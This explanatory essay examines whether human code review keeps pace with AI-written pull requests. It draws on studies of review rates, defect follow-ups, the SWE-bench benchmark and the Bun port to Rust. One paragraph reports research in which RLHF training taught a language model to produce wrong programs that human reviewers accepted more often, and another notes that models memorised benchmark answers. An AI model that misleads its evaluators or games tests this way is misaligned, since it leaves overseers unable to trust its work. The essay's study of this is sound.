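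*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave its engineers a year to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged per month. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

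The engineers reached the target in the tenth month. By then, the total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many as before.

| Type of review | Share at the start | Share at the end | Number at the end, per 100 pull requests in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 211 |
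| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% | 65 |
| Silent approval only | about 50% | about 50% | about 150 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 99 |
| AI review | about 19% | about 84% | 260 |

The last column is each final share multiplied by 310. These estimates are rough because they rely on the starting shares also holding in early 2025. They suggest that people reviewed more changes than before and commented on more of them (65, up from 39), but the number of changes no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to 99.

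Nearly all of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled.

Reviewers usually report defects in comments, so an approval without comment normally means that the reviewer found none, either because the change was fine or because she didn't read it closely. Half of the pull requests were already approved without any comment before AI wrote much of the code.

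The share of reviews with comments fell from 39% to 21%, which may mean that reviewers were running out of time. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so a reviewer with twice as many pull requests had roughly three and a half times as much to read. But AI reviewers were now commenting on most changes, often before a person looked, so people may have commented less because the AI had already made the obvious points.

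Reviewers don't seem to have avoided AI-authored changes in particular. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those with the AI label were just as likely to receive a human review. After the target was announced, AI-labeled pull requests also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. Human review declined partly because the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval late in the period.

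The company also cleared its backlog because, under that policy, fewer changes had to wait for a person's comments, which made merging faster overall. Among pull requests that did get a human comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge. This threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026.

Few companies combine unlimited spending on AI tools with a public target for pull requests, so human review may decline less elsewhere. Still, this company went from reviewing nearly all of its changes to leaving a third without human review in about two years.

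### No sudden rise in reverts or fixes

If the company's new review process had let through many more serious defects, developers should have had to revert (undo) or repair more changes soon after merging them. He et al. found no sudden worsening, and reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before.

They also looked at whether an author opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging a change. Authors did so after 45.5% of changes, and 5.3 percentage points more often if the change was AI-authored. But they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often after AI-authored changes, which suggests they were busier in general. The difference between the two increases was well within what chance could produce, both after one week and after two.

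He and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The AI label wasn't assigned at random and may have gone to safer changes. As the number of pull requests grows, reverts can become a smaller share of the total even if there are more of them. Neither measure covers outages or code that becomes harder to maintain. Without data on which files a fix altered, nobody can tell whether it repaired the earlier change or something unrelated. This is probably why nearly half of all changes had a "follow-up fix" within a week.

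Both measures could easily miss the refund fault. The accountant noticed it after three weeks, so the fix came too late to count, and it wouldn't have counted anyway if a different developer wrote it. The shop also wouldn't revert the change, because it would want to keep its discount codes.

At the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, the statistical model implies that each developer opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He and colleagues could not tell whether developers were using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs or repairing defects in new AI-written code. They identified bug fixes largely from titles, and AI tools may title the same work differently from people.

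The flat revert rate is therefore good evidence against an immediate collapse in quality, but weak evidence that people can stop reviewing a third of changes without harming quality. The rate may have stayed flat because AI reviewers caught the defects that people no longer looked for, a possibility that a later section examines.

### Public projects on GitHub

Human review is much rarer in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, which are users' bookmarks. Of these pull requests, 61.4% had no recorded review and another 22.7% had comments only from AI reviewers, so about 84% had no recorded human review.

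Duma and colleagues also compared pull requests by agents and by people in the same repositories. Human-written changes went unreviewed about as often as agents' changes, so people don't seem to neglect agents' work in particular. The last row of this table and some of the percentages are calculated from their counts.

| | Agents, all repositories | Agents, shared repositories | People, shared repositories |
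|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI review only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Some human participation | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Direct human review comments per pull request | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.74 |

In the shared repositories, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of human ones. In the other repositories, the figure for agents' pull requests was only about 10%. Whether people review a change therefore seems to depend more on the project than on whether an agent wrote it. Some of the other repositories may have only one active developer, who merges her agent's work with no one else to review it.

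"Human participation" covers any comment by a person, including instructions to an AI agent. Duma and colleagues call these instructions "agent steering" and give the example "@coderabbit fix lint failure", which asks an AI tool to fix a code style problem. In the shared repositories, steering made up 25.9% of human comments on agents' pull requests, but only 1.6% of human comments on people's pull requests.

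It is hard to say whether steering should count as review. A developer who tells the shop's agent to make refunds use the discounted price has found a defect by reading the code, but one who tells it to run the tests again may not have read anything. Both comments are steering, so counting all steering as review would include some people who never looked at the code, while counting none of it would miss real reviews.

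Excluding comments that steer an agent or address other automated tools, agents' pull requests received an average of 0.43 human comments, compared with 0.74 for pull requests written by humans. Counting every steering comment as review narrows the gap to 0.60 versus 0.75. The gap may be a poor measure of scrutiny, because the counts include short replies such as "done" and "thanks". Human authors may have written some of these about their own changes, whereas an agent's replies would count as AI comments. Duma and colleagues also didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

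Someone may have reviewed a pull request without leaving a record. Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed because they couldn't distinguish a silent approval from no review. If He and colleagues had used this rule, the human review rate at their company would have fallen from about 39% to 21%, instead of from 89% to 68%. Silent approvals could therefore explain much of the difference between the two studies.

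A developer may also read an agent's code in her editor before the agent opens the pull request, and GitHub wouldn't record that. Duma and colleagues don't say they excluded pull requests that were never merged, so some of the unreviewed ones may have been abandoned before they needed review. The 84% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share that nobody reviewed.

### Review at 655 software firms

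Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied a much larger group of companies in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed. According to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), the paper's November 2026 version covers 445 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026. Chen and Stratton compared firms before and after they adopted coding agents. Firms adopted them at different times, so an industry-wide trend is less likely to explain the results.

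| Measure | Change after a firm adopted coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Tasks completed in Jira, a program for tracking work | +13.7% (borderline evidence) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |

The firms moved people from writing code to reviewing it. By these estimates, review labour grew about as fast as the number of lines, so reviewers had about as much time per line as before. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. Reviewers may keep up with a 40% increase in code but fall behind when it triples.

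Two days before his summary of the paper, Woodruff wrote that most teams respond to the large volume of AI-written code by approving it without real scrutiny. After reading the paper, he withdrew that claim and concluded that the typical firm reviews code more closely. He also noted that the number of reported bugs per developer hadn't changed significantly, and inferred that reviewers were catching the additional faults.

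The evidence doesn't fully support that. Longer reviews and more comments per change don't show what share of changes people reviewed. If a team stops reviewing simple changes and discusses difficult ones at length, the average number of comments can rise while fewer changes receive any. Bug reports may also lag behind the code, and Woodruff acknowledges that they are a poor substitute for a count of outages.

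AI reviewers may have written many of the additional comments. An earlier version of the paper, which used data up to March 2026, found that comments per pull request rose 35% and that AI wrote 23% of comments, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026). If the 35% includes AI comments, and AI wrote almost none before, people wrote about 4% more comments per pull request (1.35 × 0.77 ≈ 1.04).

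That version also reports that the share of pull requests a human reviewer sent back for corrections almost doubled. This is better evidence that people were reading the code, because a reviewer has to look at a change before sending it back. The share may have risen because reviewers became stricter or because the code became worse.

AI reviewers took part in 10.8% of pull requests in the earlier data, compared with about 84% at the end of He and colleagues' study. Most of the 655 firms may therefore still be handling the extra code by asking people to review more. The company with the target did something similar in 2025, when its queue grew longer, before it began letting changes bypass human reviewers.

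The firms are also not a random sample, since all of them use Jellyfish, a product for tracking engineers' work. Woodruff suspects that companies willing to pay for it are more disciplined than most. Jellyfish supplied the data, describes Chen and Stratton as its "collaborators", and has an interest in research that shows the value of such data.

Evidence from outside Jellyfish also suggests that human work limits the gains from AI. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that large increases in coding led to much smaller increases in released software, and they attributed the gap to human bottlenecks later in the process. Those bottlenecks would include testing and product decisions as well as review.

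### What engineers say about their own reviews

In a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, 82% of respondents said developers at their organisation still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*, reports that 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe took part and 325 finished.

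The survey result conflicts less with the records than it seems to. At He and colleagues' company, people still reviewed 68% of pull requests at the end, so an engineer there could truthfully have answered "most". The survey also asked for an impression of the whole organisation, which respondents may not know well. They may also not want to admit that nobody reads the code.

"Manually review" can also describe a superficial check. Asked how well they understand the AI-generated code they review, 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A reviewer who understands the discount feature's purpose but not every detail could approve the refund fault and still report that she had reviewed the change.

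If reviewers can't read every change closely, a team can limit the damage by having them focus on the riskiest ones, as in the example at the start of this section. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that most of his company's low-risk changes ship without human review. But this works only if someone can tell which changes are risky, and 68% of respondents said that reviewers don't consistently know which ones need closer review. The discount feature might well have looked low-risk, because the diff never touched the refund function.

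Only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks escaped defects. The others would have trouble telling whether the changes they chose not to review were safe.

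## What an approval says about the outcome

A team that doesn't track escaped defects relies almost entirely on approval to judge whether a change will work. An approval's reliability depends on how many changes were defective before review, how many of those reviewers block, and how many sound changes they block by mistake.

### How far an approval lowers the risk

Take 100 changes, of which 30 have a functional defect. The reviewer stops half of the defective changes and 10% of the sound ones. (All three numbers are illustrative.) She therefore stops 15 defective changes and 7 sound ones and approves the other 78, of which 15 are defective:

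0.15 / (0.15 + 0.63) ≈ 19%.

Approval is useful evidence that a change has no defects, but 19% of approved changes still have at least one, compared with 30% of changes before review.

The same calculation is easier to reuse in the form of odds:

odds after approval = odds before × (share of defective changes approved / share of sound changes approved).

If 30% of changes are defective, and a reviewer approves 50% of the defective changes and 90% of the sound ones, the odds that an approved change is defective are 30/70 × 0.5/0.9, or about 0.24, which is a probability of 19%. The second fraction, about 0.56, measures how informative the approval is. It is 1 for a reviewer who approves everything or who rejects half of all changes at random, so approvals from either give the team no information. Rejecting more changes makes an approval more informative only if the reviewer is more likely to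 reject defective changes than sound ones.

The next table varies the inputs. The 21% and 65% are the detection rates for the two vulnerabilities in the vacation experiment. Using them here assumes that a reviewer who finds the defect stops the change.

| Defective before review | Defective changes stopped | Sound changes stopped | Defective among approved changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 6% |
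| 30% | 50% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| 30% | 21% | 10% | 27% |
| 30% | 65% | 10% | 14% |

In the first three rows the reviewer is equally good, but the share of approved changes with a defect ranges from 6% to 45%. If a team switches to a worse coding agent or gives its agent harder tasks, an approval will be weaker evidence that a change has no defect, even though the reviewers are as good as before.

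Approvals also mean less when some of them come from people who didn't read the change. If the reviewer in the example reads only half of the changes and approves the rest unread, she stops 25% of the defective changes and 5% of the sound ones. About 25% of the changes she approves are then defective.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people accept wrong programs from a language model when time is short. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. They accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs from a small model trained on correct solutions. After further training that rewarded the model for passing simple tests like the ones the students tended to write, they accepted 47.9% of its wrong programs. With the other inputs from the example, 12% of accepted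 programs would be wrong before the further training and 19% after it. The participants were students, the tasks were short puzzles and the model is long out of date, so neither rate is a good estimate for developers who review a current agent's work. But the detection rate fell even though the students spent slightly longer on each program, so a team can't assume that its reviewers' detection rate will stay the same when the model changes.

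### Changes with more than one defect

The calculation above treats a change as either defective or sound, but a large change can have many defects, and the reviewer has to find them all.

The number of defects per change might follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the mean, *m*, is 0.5 defects per change, about 61% of changes have none, 30% have one and 9% have more. Review finds each defect with probability *p*, and the author fixes everything it finds. The number of escaped defects then also follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean of *m*(1 − *p*), and the chance that none escapes is

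exp(−*m*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* at 0.5, this chance is 78% if *m* is 0.5 but only 8% if *m* is 5. The inputs in this table are again illustrative:

| Mean number of defects | No review | Review finds 50% | Review finds 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 78% | 90% |
| 1 | 37% | 61% | 82% |
| 2 | 14% | 37% | 67% |
| 5 | 1% | 8% | 37% |

For changes that average 5 defects, reviewers would have to find 95% of the defects to give a 78% chance that none remain. No experiment in the earlier sections came close to that detection rate.

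Splitting the change doesn't help by itself. If an agent divides it into ten pull requests with an average of 0.5 defects each, review has a 78% chance of letting no defects through in any given one, but the chance of letting none through in all ten is 0.78¹⁰, or 8%, the same as for the unsplit change. Splitting helps only if it raises *p*, and as an earlier section showed, it can lower *p* for defects that span files.

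If defects cluster in some of the changes, the formula underestimates how often a change has no defects left after review. For example, half of the changes might have no defects and the other half an average of ten. The overall mean is still 5, but with a detection rate of 50%, about half of the changes end up with none, instead of 8%.

Clustering also affects how a team should interpret a review with many findings. If every change had the same *m*, the team could learn nothing about the number of missed defects from the number found, because each defect is found or missed independently of the others. In practice, *m* varies, and a change with more findings probably has a higher *m*. Suppose half of the changes have an average of 0.5 defects and the other half an average of 5, and the reviewer can't tell them apart but finds half of the defects in each. If she finds nothing, the change has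 about 0.5 defects left on average. If she finds three and the author fixes them, it has about 2.5 left on average. A long list of corrected defects is therefore a reason to review the change again.

### Follow-up fixes to agents' merged changes

Counting later repairs is the nearest thing to a test of these calculations on real changes. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed pull requests by five coding agents in popular GitHub projects after the projects merged them. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so current agents may do better or worse.

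The researchers first looked for candidate fixes, which were later "fix" pull requests that the same project merged within 30 days and that changed at least one of the same files. They excluded files that change all the time, such as changelogs. Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests with a full 30 days of history, 22.9% had a candidate fix.

Two of the researchers then checked whether the later pull request in each pair corrected something the earlier one had introduced. They labelled a sample of 50 pairs by hand, and a language model labelled the rest. A verified fix followed 4.5% of the merged pull requests (203). One of the researchers checked 60 of the model's positive labels and found 54 correct. Adjusting for the false positives lowers the rate to about 4.1%.

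About four fifths of the pull requests with a candidate fix had none that passed the check, which suggests that a later fix to the same file usually repairs something else. Rahman and colleagues may therefore have labelled too many files "latent buggy" (57%), because their keyword rule also relied on a later fix to the same file.

The share of merged changes that are defective is probably higher than 4.5%. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues describe their verified rates as lower bounds, because their method misses fixes in other files, fixes after the first 30 days and fixes inside pull requests of another type. It also misses defects that nobody has repaired, as any count of later fixes does. The method would miss the shop's refund fault, because the repair would be in a file that the discount pull request didn't change.

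The relation is

rate of verified fixes = share of merged changes with a defect × share of those that get a fix the method can count.

The data fit either of two defect rates. A rate of 4.5% means that 9% of merged changes were defective if half of the defective changes get such a fix, or 19% if just under a quarter do, as in the first example. Many of these changes were also merged without careful approval, since most agent pull requests in such projects have no recorded human review.

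### Agents' merges compared with people's

Comparing agents with human authors is more informative than the agents' rate alone, because the method misses the same kinds of fixes for both. Over the same period, 3.68% of agents' merged changes and 2.34% of people's had a verified fix. Within the same projects, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% range 1.10 to 2.39), and the probability was 1.59 times as high.

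Agents' merges needed a verified fix about 1.6 times as often as human merges, but the reason isn't clear. The researchers compared changes within each project but didn't match them by size or difficulty. Working habits may also differ. The same agent that wrote the change opened 69.6% of the fixes to agents' merges, and a developer who works with an agent may merge early and then have it make corrections that a human colleague would have made before the merge. The flat revert rate at the company that tripled its pull requests doesn't contradict the result, because a team that fixes a change doesn't need to revert it.

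Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also examined whether four signals visible at the merge could have predicted the later fixes: the time under review, the number of commits, the amount of code changed after the first version, and the number of review comments and similar items. Across all projects, these signals were nearly the same for merges with and without a later fix. Those with a fix had slightly shorter reviews and slightly fewer review items.

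Within a project, and with the number of files held constant, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix, and one with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds. The result for review items is the reverse of the one across all projects. This may be because projects with little review have more fixes overall, while the most discussed changes within any one project have the most problems.

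Most pull requests have only a few commits, so a tenfold difference is large. With each doubling of the number of commits, the odds of a verified fix rise by a factor of roughly 1.7. If a pull request would otherwise have a 4.5% chance of a verified fix, one with ten times as many commits would have about a 22% chance. A team could use the commit count to pick changes for a second look, but it would miss most of the faulty ones because pull requests with few commits are so common.

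This fits the argument about long lists of findings. A change that needed many rounds of correction probably had more defects to begin with, and some of them remain after the last round. But the number of commits may also reflect how much code changed, since the comparison controls for the number of files but not the number of lines.

### What a code analyser finds after the merge

A team can check merged code for defects before anyone notices one. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) used SonarQube, a program that checks code against a list of rules without running it. They ran it on the code before and after each of 1,210 merged bug fixes that coding agents had written for Python projects, and kept only the new issues.

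The reported counts add up to 1,190 new issues in 190 (about 16%) of the pull requests. Of these, 89% were "code smells" such as duplicated text and overly complex functions, which are evolvability defects. Another 7% were security-sensitive lines that someone should check, and 4% (48 issues) were bugs. SonarQube rated 41 of the 48 bugs at its highest severity. Nearly half were calls to a function with the wrong number of arguments, which normally crash the program when they run.

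The totals depend heavily on a few pull requests. One pull request by the agent Cursor had 233 issues, a fifth of the total. When Cynthia and colleagues divided the issues by the number of changed lines, they found no significant difference between the agents. They had no human-written fixes for comparison, so the results don't show that agents do worse than people.

The other 84% of fixes may still have had defects. SonarQube can detect a call with too many arguments, but it has no rule that a refund must match the price the customer paid. It can also raise false alarms. The study still shows that projects merge some changes with faults that a free tool would have flagged, and reviewers don't need to look for those themselves.

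### When tests and maintainers disagree

Researchers often judge a change by running tests on it, because tests are quick and give a clear result. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known example, has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A solution counts as correct if it passes the tests for its problem.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares those tests with the judgement of maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by AI models. The maintainers knew that the patches had passed the tests but weren't told which ones came from AI.

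The maintainers would not have merged about half of the passing patches, even after METR adjusted for their inconsistency. To measure that inconsistency, METR had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and they accepted only 68%. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%.

The maintainers approved only 68% of the patches that their own projects had already accepted, which matters for anyone who treats an expert's decision as the truth. With only 47 patches, the true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. Standards may have changed since the original merge, and the maintainers couldn't run the project's automated checks. Much of the disagreement seems to concern finishing touches, because the maintainers rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to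 being ready.

If all 47 patches worked, these reviewers stopped 32% of sound changes. Using that rate instead of 10% in the first example raises the share of approved changes that are defective from 19% to 24%, because fewer sound changes are approved.

Some of the rejected AI patches had passed the tests but didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, so their rejection is weak evidence about the outcome. METR also points out that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a person would normally revise the patch. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

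Tests can also fail correct work. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), experienced engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. One of the company's models hadn't solved these 138 consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In one, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another, the description covers only one of the three faults that the tests check.

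The 59.4% applies to problems that a model often failed, which are the most likely to have flawed tests. The audit found 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. Three experts had independently reviewed every problem in 2024 to remove this kind of flaw. In the audit, at least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they knew beforehand that it might be flawed.

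METR found much less of this. Its maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, and they would have accepted a patch for only 1 of the 27 problems. The two findings can both be right, because a patch can fail an unfair test and still be bad, and these maintainers were strict. The 27 problems also came from three projects and weren't a random sample.

OpenAI found that the models it examined could reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified problems or their solutions from memory, so a model may pass only because it has already seen the answer. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark now marks it as "Flawed".

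Errors in an outcome measure can cancel out in the total and still mislead a team about individual changes. For example, if 19 of 100 approved changes are defective, and 60% of the defective changes and 10% of the sound ones fail the tests, then about 11 defective changes and 8 sound ones fail. The total of 19 or 20 failures nearly matches the number of defective changes, but about two fifths of the failures are false alarms, and about 8 defective changes pass. A team that scored its reviewers against these tests would blame them for approving the 8 sound changes that failed and credit them for approving the 8 defective ones that passed.

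### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

In May 2026, an engineer approved a change too large for anyone to read. It translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used an early version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model to translate the 535,496 lines of code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the work took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at a time.

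The final diff added 1,009,272 lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need more than 2,500 hours to read them, or well over a year of full-time work, even without comparing them with the old code.

Sumner read selectively. He checked the guide that told Claude how to translate each pattern, watched the output for signs of trouble, and compared much of the new code with the old by hand, though he gives no figure. Two AI reviewers looked at every line, and he checked whether they were catching real differences. When he found a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions and had Claude redo the work instead of correcting the code himself.

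Sumner's confidence rested mainly on tests. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same ones could run on the old version and the new. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. In the first run on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed, although the AI reviewers had already reviewed the code. Sumner merged the change on 14 May, once every test passed on all six platforms. He confirmed that the tests were running and reports that nobody had skipped or deleted any.

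By 8 July, the team knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version and no longer did, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, someone comparing the two versions line by line would have seen matching lines that checked the result of a function that adds a file to a list. In Zig, the function ran every time. The Rust compiler removes that kind of check from the released program, and it removed the function call inside the check too. As a result, the feature worked in the developers' own builds but broke for users.

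A careful reader had a better chance of catching another regression, because a comment above the faulty line identified its value as a placeholder. The reader would still have had to spot it in a diff of a million lines. Claude had used 64 where the old code usually used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and large projects hit the limit.

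Nineteen faults in a million lines is few, but the count covers only known regressions and comes from someone with an interest in the result. It also dates from six weeks before the first stable release. People were already using the new version of Bun by then, because Anthropic had built it into its coding tool, Claude Code, in June. Willison (2026) supports this with an unreleased Bun version number found in his own copy of Claude Code. But Claude Code's users exercise only the parts of Bun that Claude Code needs. The hosting company Prisma tested the new version against memory leaks and connection failures it had run into with the old one. Its results are good evidence that those faults were gone, but Prisma was not searching for new ones.

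The stable release came on 20 August, after several missed dates that Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists among his reasons for losing confidence in the project. The delays could mean that the port had more problems than the team expected, or that the team was being careful. *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) lists 202 fixed issues two weeks after the release, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists another 166 in October. These shouldn't be added to the 19, because they can include old bugs and faults in new features. Bun also fixes a lot of issues generally, and *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,900 since version 1.3. A fairer count would check whether each bug that users have reported since August also occurs in the last Zig version. Those that don't, and that aren't in new features, probably came from the port or from later work on the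 Rust code.

Nobody could reasonably have read the approval of a change this big as a forecast that no defect would escape. With an average of 19 escaped defects, the Poisson probability of none is less than one in a hundred million. Sumner made no such forecast. He merged the port when he was confident enough to commit to it but released it later, which left three months to find faults before most users had the new version.

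Most agent-written changes lack a safeguard as strong as Bun's. Bun's old version defined what the new one should do, and tests built up over years recorded that behaviour. The shop's discount codes are new, so there is no earlier behaviour to compare them with, and the only tests may be the ones the agent wrote.

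## Practices that help human reviewers find more

A team without tests as thorough as Bun's depends more on what its reviewers notice. Small changes make review easier, and splitting unrelated work into separate pull requests may also help. The team can also give reviewers better instructions, rearrange what they see, add a second reviewer, or leave some kinds of defect to a tool.

### Instructions to look for security faults

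The easiest practice is to tell reviewers what to look for. In the vacation experiment, a warning helped 13 of 28 people find an SQL injection they had missed. But they were also seeing the code a second time, and they knew for certain that it contained a vulnerability. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, ran a fairer test by telling randomly chosen groups what to look for before their only review.

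Researchers asked 150 people, most of them with at least three years as professional developers, to review a 160-line Java change that registers users of a web service. They had planted two flaws in it. If a database command failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also used MD5, an outdated method of scrambling data such as passwords, which attackers can now defeat.

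One group received no special instructions. The researchers told the other three groups that they were interested in security issues and explained what a vulnerability is. One of these three also had to work through a checklist of 22 questions, and another through a checklist of 7 questions chosen to fit the change.

| Instructions | Participants | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
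| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 chosen questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper gives 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%.

Counting both flaws, the detection rate was 12% without the instruction and 54% in the other three groups, about four and a half times as high. Braz and colleagues write that participants who received the instruction were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is another odds ratio. Only one person in the group without the instruction found the logged password, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Even if the true rate without the instruction were 15%, the instruction would have tripled it.

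Instructing reviewers to focus on security can redirect their attention, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. Among reviewers who didn't get the instruction, the most common reason for missing the logged password was that they were focusing on something other than security. Most of those who received only the instruction and still missed the use of MD5 blamed a lack of knowledge or experience.

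Reviewers could recognise both flaws from a few lines of code. The instruction may help less with a missing check, since only 7 of the 52 people who had missed the unchecked quantity in the vacation experiment found it after the warning. The registration change had no other planted defects, so the experiment can't show whether people who concentrate on security miss more bugs of other kinds. Participants also saw the instruction only once, and developers who see it on every pull request may stop reading it.

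### Checklists and review strategies

In the security experiment, neither checklist did significantly better than the plain instruction, even though both had questions that pointed to the two flaws. The groups were small, however, and a rough 95% range for the short checklist's effect on finding MD5 runs from 13 percentage points worse to 28 points better.

*Testing the value of checklists in code inspections* (Hatton, 2008) compared 308 inspections of the same piece of code and found no statistically significant benefit from checklists. A large benefit would probably have shown up in that many inspections. Results from other experiments are mixed. Braz and colleagues cite one in which students with a checklist found more issues and made half as many false reports, and three that found no significant difference, two of which used requirements documents instead of code.

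An ordinary checklist leaves reviewers to decide where and when to apply each question. Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, also tested a guided checklist, in which a tool takes the reviewer through the change step by step and shows only the relevant questions. They analysed the results of 67 developers, most of whom didn't regularly review code. Each developer reviewed three changes to the jEdit text editor, one small and two large.

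| | No aid (29 people) | Checklist (23 people) | Guided checklist (15 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, small change | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Defects found, first large change | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Defects found, second large change | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Defects found, all three changes | 7.0% | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Average total time | 51 minutes | 52 minutes | 82 minutes |

The overall differences weren't significant. The guided checklist did best on the small change and worst on the first large one, and the people who used it took half an hour longer on average. The ordinary checklist could have lowered the overall detection rate by about 4 percentage points or raised it by about 10. A 10-point rise would more than double the unaided rate, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

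It may also not apply to competent reviewers, because these participants found so few defects. In Baum and colleagues' experiment, which also used one small and two large changes to jEdit, reviewers found about 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the large ones.

Expert reviewers may benefit little from following a fixed sequence of steps. For *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), researchers watched and interviewed reviewers whom others had recommended as great, and found that they used opportunistic strategies to understand and judge real changes. The study didn't test whether these strategies helped them find more defects, but it suggests that a team should try a step-by-step procedure on newcomers first.

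### Reading the tests first and seeing earlier comments

In an experiment by Spadini and colleagues (2019), described by Davila and Nunes, reviewers who read the tests before the production code (the code that users run) found more of the defects in the tests than reviewers who read the production code first. Both groups found the same proportion of defects in the production code, even though tests show what the author expects the code to do and so might make its defects easier to notice.

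For production code, this is a null result. But defects in tests matter more when an agent has written both the tests and the code. Suppose the shop's agent had included a test that expects refunds at the list price. A reviewer who reads that test first may notice the mistake before she sees code that makes the same one. If the agent wrote no refund test, she has to notice that it is missing, whichever order she reads in.

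Spadini and colleagues (2020) showed participants a review comment about a bug to test whether such comments make reviewers look for more bugs of the same kind and overlook others. According to Fregnan and colleagues, the comment didn't make participants overlook other kinds of defect, and it reminded them of bugs they don't usually look for.

A visible comment can therefore work a little like the security instruction, but Tufano and colleagues found that reviewers who start from an AI-written review tend to stay near the places it mentions. Teams that want two independent reviews could hide each reviewer's comments until both have finished, then let each read the other's comments and review the change again.

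### Putting files in a better order

Many developers dislike reading files in alphabetical order. Rahman, Codabux and Roy surveyed 1,355 developers for *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), and only 109 of the 1,069 who rated alphabetical order considered it optimal. When asked what they would prefer, developers most often mentioned sorting files by dependency (489 responses), grouping them by module or purpose (452), linking related files (427), and putting the most critical changes first (405).

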